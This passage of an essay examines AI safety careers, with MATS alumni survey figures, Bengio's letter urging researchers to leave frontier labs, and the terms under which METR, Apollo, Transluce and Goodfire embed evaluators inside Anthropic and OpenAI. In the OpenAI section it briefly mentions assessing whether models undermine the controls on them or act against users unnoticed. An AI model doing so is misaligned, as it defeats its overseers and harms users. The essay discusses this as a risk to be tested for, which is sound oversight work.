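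The head of the job board replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but that he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement. The board aimed to help people find work on important problems, or build career capital for it, and this sometimes meant advertising jobs at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. Since the scandal, the only OpenAI jobs it had listed were in direct safety work and information security, which includes protecting the company's models from theft.

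The restriction makes sense if the job board mainly affects who fills a job. OpenAI would have found a security engineer without the advertisement, but perhaps one who cared less about the danger. The older advice about career capital is harder to defend, because a reader who trained at OpenAI could take her skills to a safety group, as 80,000 Hours hoped, or to a startup like Mechanize.

The rule matters more now that the job board focuses more on AI. In July 2026 the charity stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept junior ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that AI had improved faster that year than its author expected, which made work on AI seem far more important by comparison. Other advisers discourage people from working at AI companies more strongly than 80,000 Hours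 does. One writer on the EA Forum always advises software engineers against taking any role at a frontier company, because its main output is research that makes AI more capable.

### How many people move

No survey covers everyone who has worked in AI safety, so the best figures come from training programmes. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

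MATS originally published a figure of 7%, but corrected it because two of the five people counted were outside the survey's scope and two others had answered too late. Including the two late responses would have made the share 3 in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

The missing answers affect the result more than the correction does. About 85 alumni didn't reply, and someone who has left AI safety has less reason to fill in a form about it. If one in ten of the alumni who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6%.

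Respondents also classified their own work. Most of those on safety teams at frontier companies chose "alignment/control", though some also chose capabilities. Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI in 2017 would have counted as safety researchers under this approach while it developed the training method that later made ChatGPT useful. People's descriptions of their own work therefore can't settle the old disagreement about what that work speeds up.

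MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It gives no response rate and warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It also gives no figure for capabilities work. Its breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, implies that about 95% of them worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier company, so most must be in both categories. But its written summary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. The categories are too loose to show how many alumni now build more capable models.

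MATS reports in its recruitment notices that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The other 20% could be doing anything from a doctorate in another subject to training models at OpenAI.

A forum user made another estimate from public profiles, so it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Of 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS, the user estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier companies but not on explicit safety teams. The user worked quickly, relied on AI tools and personal judgement, and called the result only a rough guide. The figure may include lawyers and policy staff who don't make models better, and it leaves out anyone at a smaller capabilities venture like Mechanize.

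Together these figures suggest that a few alumni in every hundred move directly into capabilities work. Even a few people can matter a lot. Three people from Epoch founded Mechanize, and a small group at OpenAI scaled up GPT. The rate for experienced forecasters could be quite different, since MATS mostly trains people early in their careers in the field.

One defender of MATS argued that even a much higher rate would be acceptable. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the trainees went into capabilities work. This is a good argument if the ratio is what matters. But the 500 new capabilities researchers also make that workforce 5% larger, and if AI arrives sooner as a result, all 1,500 safety researchers have less time to finish their work. The example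 also assumes that none of the trainees would have found these jobs without the programme.

### Startups that count as safety

MATS says about a tenth of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Funders pay to train people partly because they hope for ventures like these.

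A startup is labelled by its founders' aim at the time of the count, but its people and its business can change later. A count in June 2023 could have included Beren Millidge, who soon left Apollo for Zyphra. One respondent to the 2024 survey was co-founding a for-profit safety company "with a product". Such a company needs customers, and the richest customers for a tool that explains or tests AI models are the developers, who may use it to find out why a model fails and then build a better one. A funder who wants to know whether a safety startup has become a capabilities venture would learn more from its customer list than from its mission statement.

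### Bengio's call to leave

By autumn 2026, some of the strongest pressure on safety researchers was to leave AI companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and he didn't single out Anthropic.

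On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He began by admitting that for years he had mistakenly played down warnings about AI because he wanted to go on doing research he loved, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT appeared. He suspected that people at the companies were now deceiving themselves in a similar way. He quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own part of it safe.

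Bengio thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with their company's main goal of releasing the next model. He had briefed the United Nations Security Council and found that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his, but he thinks neither man has acted as though he believed his own words.

He also rejects the companies' usual defence, that China or a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. He argues that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, nobody should want to win the race. But this argument doesn't address what will happen if a safety researcher leaves and the race goes on without her. Bengio concedes that safety researchers have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

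He has a stake in where these people go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will obey human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, he was seeking billions more, and the letter invited readers to join efforts like his. LawZero partly fits the pattern critics see in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, since it too promises more care and needs enormous sums. It has no shareholders and gets much of its money from governments, which may protect it from some of the pressures that changed the others. But OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, and an AI that reliably follows instructions would be a very useful product.

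### The case for staying

Carlsmith had answered much of this argument eleven months earlier. He distinguished whether a company is good for the world from whether a particular person's work there is. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure than he would have liked. He also knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and thought most of those researchers were right to work there.

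Carlsmith agreed with Bengio that slowing AI down was extremely important, but he doubted that outsiders were always better placed to bring it about. A company can publish credible evidence that its own models are dangerous, show others how to test for danger, and support regulation, and safety-minded staff can push it to do so. He also pointed out that many plans for a slowdown are meant to buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do it.

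Carlsmith's weakest answer was to critics who say Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which encourages groupthink and makes others reluctant to criticise the company. He accepted that this was a real problem and that he was adding to it, but thought his own project would be more valuable at Anthropic than elsewhere. If every researcher makes that judgement separately, the concentration keeps growing, and Tallinn's defence of his investments had the same flaw.

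The argument for staying depends on insiders pushing for restraint, and some have done so openly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter had signed anonymously, so it seems that many still didn't feel free to speak under their own names. The signatures also don't show that any company slowed down.

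Coxon's resignation suggests that people who leave and people who stay can support each other. He drew attention by resigning, and colleagues who stayed made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. If everyone who shared his fears had already left on advice like Bengio's, no one inside could have backed him up. Benton chose a third option by moving to METR, which evaluates the companies' systems but does not build them.

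## Evaluators inside AI companies, 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company. Benton, a former Anthropic employee, had just joined METR when Anthropic let six METR staff work in its offices in October 2026, with access close to an employee's. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other groups.

Ruth, the invented evaluator, left her nonprofit knowing one weakness of one unreleased model. An evaluator embedded in a company may know how it trains all its models and how much computing power it has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish such facts, but wants evaluators to see them and report what they imply about risk. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving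 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By Anthropic's account, then, some METR staff know things that could help a rival build AI faster.

Even a loyal team will probably lose someone eventually. If each of the six has a 5% chance per year of leaving for a capabilities venture, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves within two years is about 46%.

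Conjecture and MIRI had dealt with this problem by limiting what each person learned. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that doesn't work well for evaluators. Until recently, outside testers often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. But a model can do damage earlier, while the company is using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators need to see in order to judge.

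### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic gave the six METR staff company equipment, desks and the use of its internal tools. Their access is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes one reason to go easy on Anthropic, but evaluators who hope to work there still have a reason to do so.

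METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information, but METR may tell readers that it did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

These terms are better for METR than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after Anthropic's announcement but under an older arrangement. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It made no redactions and asked for only minor changes. But reviewers may leave out what they expect a company to reject, so the absence of redactions is only mild evidence that the old terms did no harm.

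The November assessment was a harder test of the new terms. The redactions had a narrow purpose but covered a lot of material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers can see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence. This is a greater loss because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another researcher might have read it differently.

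Anthropic's other evaluators, who include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. The company is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her view is reasonable, because an assessment that only six people could ever carry out is difficult for anyone else to confirm, though her employer might benefit if companies agreed with her.

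### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead describes giving each group access chosen for a particular assessment. Besides METR and Apollo Research, OpenAI picked Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models.

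| Group | What it will assess | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests measure behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
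| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which is outside the company's management, will receive the full, unredacted report.

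Apollo's agreement also says that Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell its team in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the group's freedom to explain its working conditions and their limits, and treats it as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, had forbidden people to reveal that any restriction existed.

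AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to. He conceded that the agreements might satisfy the voluntary accord OpenAI had signed at the White House, but not Altman's own pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

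By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Narrow access helps OpenAI protect its secrets, because an assessor who has seen less can take less to a competitor, but it is a poor way to protect them if the assessor then can't answer the question she came to investigate.

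A developer can also gain an evaluator's knowledge by buying the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A rule about individual resignations would not help if a developer bought the whole company, or hired its founders and engineers, as Google did with Mechanize.

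### METR's rules on secrets

METR published an outline of its confidentiality rules in February 2026, before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it (METR, 2026). It shares most of its own methods and tasks fairly widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work.

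The strictest level covers unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know what the model can do, when the testing takes place and which developer owns it. Only they can run the model and read its output, and they use a private copy of METR's software. Everyone calls the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know its real name, and calls the company "playful-panda lab".

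Many of the rules address accidental disclosure. For example, the title of a calendar event may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Someone who truthfully says that METR has no access to one model also reveals information, because her silence about the next model will then suggest that METR has access to it. New staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interrogation. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses, and praises people who handle secrets well. Conjecture had also wanted its staff to report honest mistakes quickly, but it relied more on the threat of dismissal.

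METR warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. This rule comes close to covering the problem that troubled Mechanize's critics. If a forecaster moves her estimate from 30% to 80% the day after a confidential test, others may guess what she saw, even though she told nobody. A founder's choice of first product can reveal a secret in the same way. But METR's warning applies to staff forecasting in public, and a former employee with a startup has much more to gain from what she knows.

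METR also tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may repeat published results but should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. The rule protects the companies' secrets and METR's access. It also means that the people who know the most about a company may say less about it publicly than people without inside access. METR's right to publish its formal assessments is therefore more important, because its staff have few other ways to tell the public what they think.

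These measures suit outside testing, where METR can restrict each evaluation to a few people. They can also keep what the six learn at Anthropic from spreading to the rest of METR. But the measures can do little to limit what the six know, because Anthropic deliberately gave them broad access.

METR's post includes no waiting period or other rule on what its staff may do after they leave. It describes background checks before hiring and regular reviews of who can open which systems, so anyone who leaves should lose access promptly. Transluce's list of terms includes no rule on later work either. An NDA or trade-secret law could still protect a company's secrets, but would leave a former evaluator free to work for its rivals.

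OpenAI's protocols cover "conflict disclosures & cool off periods". Because OpenAI groups the two together, the waiting periods are probably meant to keep a person's other jobs from biasing an assessment. A rule with that aim would naturally apply to moves between OpenAI and the groups that assess it. Unless it also covered other moves, an assessor could still join Anthropic or start her own company the week after finishing an assessment.

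AI companies punish their own staff for mishandling secrets. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. An AI company can't dismiss someone who works for METR, but it can withdraw her access, complain to METR or sue. None of these deters someone who has already resigned and been careful not to take any files.

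### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident examiners, the officials whom American regulators station inside large banks. Both work on site, read confidential records and report to an organisation outside the company. But the law requires a bank to let examiners in, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice and fine it if it refuses. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and METR has no authority to give it orders or fine it.

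METR can publish its findings and say when Anthropic has hidden the evidence for them, whereas a bank examiner's findings are normally confidential, so the public may not hear about a problem until the bank fails. Because publicity is nearly the only pressure METR can apply, keeping redactions narrow matters more for METR than it would for a bank regulator.

American law also restricts where bank examiners can work next. In 2002 the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank retired and went to work for Riggs, and Senate investigators later found serious failures in the bank's controls against money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 with a restriction that is now 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k). It covers examiners who had broad, continuing responsibility for a particular bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For a year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay from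 that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. If they do, regulators can ban them from the banking industry for up to five years, fine them up to $250,000 before inflation adjustments, or both. The head of the examiner's agency can grant a waiver.

Suppose Ruth had spent the autumn as the senior evaluator at Anthropic under a rule like the one for bank examiners. She couldn't join Anthropic for a year, but she could immediately start at OpenAI or found her company. The bank rule is meant to stop an examiner from going easy on a bank that might hire her, not to protect one bank's secrets from another, so it would not stop the move that worries people who fear AI.

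Separate federal rules forbid current and former bank examiners from disclosing confidential information from an examination without permission. These rules resemble an NDA, except that the government imposes the duty and some breaches are crimes.

The wider federal rules, in section 207 of title 18, mostly limit contact with the government. A former official may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that she worked on personally and substantially. If the matter was only under her responsibility in her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year, and the most senior face a wider two-year ban. A former official can usually take a job with a company she regulated and advise it without contacting the government herself. A similar rule at METR would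 stop a former evaluator who had joined Anthropic from negotiating with METR over redactions, but not from helping Anthropic, or anyone else, train a better model.

### Do waiting periods work?

A case at Goldman Sachs shows how a waiting period can fail. In 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, an examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Fed had barred him until the following February from taking pay from a bank he had supervised, but Goldman soon assigned him to advise that bank. He also obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

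Bansal's one-year bar covered a job at the bank he had supervised, but a different firm wanted what he knew about that bank. An AI company would be in the same position if it hired someone who had just spent months inside a competitor. The Federal Reserve responded to the Bansal case in 2016 by extending the bar to more examiners and telling its staff not to discuss official business with recently departed officers. METR could easily copy the second change without restricting anybody's career.

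*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used public CVs to track people moving between bank regulators and private firms. More regulators moved to private firms in periods of intense enforcement. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought this fitted the explanation that firms pay for knowledge of complicated rules. If examiners were being lenient in exchange for jobs, fewer should have moved when enforcement was strict. The finding is reassuring about corruption but less so about AI evaluators, because critics don't want capabilities ventures to have evaluators' knowledge.

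Waiting periods also burden the people they bind. The one-year ban on lobbying a former agency generally applies only at or above a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that unusually many federal employees earned just less than that amount. Some of them seem to have given up pay to avoid the ban. This shows that people care about even a mild restriction, though not how many good candidates it kept from applying. METR competes for staff with companies that pay far more, so it could hardly impose a much stricter rule without losing some staff.

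METR would also have trouble enforcing a ban on its staff joining AI companies, because it is based in California, where a promise not to do so would almost certainly be void. Congress could create a ban by statute, as it did for bank examiners. Until then, an AI company could announce that it won't hire anyone who has evaluated it in the past year. That would address an evaluator's hope of a job at Anthropic, but it wouldn't cover an evaluator who wants to found a rival.

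### METR's ties to Anthropic

The writer SE Gyges attacked the comparison with bank supervisors a month before Anthropic published its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He begins with METR's admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that accounting standards would probably require people with such ties to withdraw, since an accountant can't audit someone she has dated or lived with.

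He also thinks METR is far too small. It has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Even if all six embedded evaluators work full-time, they can look closely at only a small part of what Anthropic does. Finally, he objects that Anthropic can throw METR out if the evaluators become a nuisance, and that METR's staff know this.

Gyges's case about money is mixed. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which he values at millions of dollars. This makes METR dependent on the companies, though any evaluator must be able to run the models. He also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic.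 Gyges suspects everyone understood that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. The same donors fund much of the research on AI safety, so their money links METR to Anthropic but doesn't show that anyone influenced a finding.

He goes too far when he calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie". METR disclosed the social ties he complains about, and it had long denied being an auditor. It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to say it had audited either model. A group that wanted to pass for a regulator probably wouldn't have done that. Anthropic made the grander claims, although METR could have objected to them more loudly.

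METR's conduct since then gives some evidence of independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already, and that Anthropic's report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published these criticisms even though Anthropic could end its access. They don't prove that METR is independent, because a friendly evaluator might be frank about a threshold and still miss, or forgive, something worse.

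Staff move between METR and AI companies in both directions. Benton's experience at Anthropic is useful to METR, but he may have to assess his former colleagues' work. METR could keep staff off assessments of their former company for a year or two, but it would lose some expertise and has few people to spare.

Accounting has a rule for moves the other way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The rule restricts the audit firm and leaves the accountant free to change jobs. METR could similarly promise to stop evaluating Anthropic for a year if one of the six took a senior post there. Since no employee would give up the right to work elsewhere, California's ban on non-competes would be much less of an obstacle. But Anthropic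 could get rid of an evaluator it disliked by hiring one of her colleagues, so the promise would need an exception for that.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years under their arrangement, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore depends on Anthropic as both a client and a supplier, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement that evaluators should be independent.

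Anthropic conceded much of this in the announcement. It said the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. This reply is reasonable, since listed companies pay their auditors and waiting for an ideal fund would leave the work undone. But Anthropic could still have reduced the conflict by choosing a firm that relied less heavily on its products.

Bank supervision shows that oversight can work even when the supervised companies pay for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, gets nearly all its money from fees on those banks. A bank has to pay for as long as it keeps its national charter. It can end the fee by switching to a state charter, but other regulators would then examine it. This option gives the agency some reason not to offend large banks. A pooled fund for AI could have a worse version of the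 same problem if developers could leave whenever they liked and face no evaluator at all, because its staff would have to worry about offending the largest contributor.
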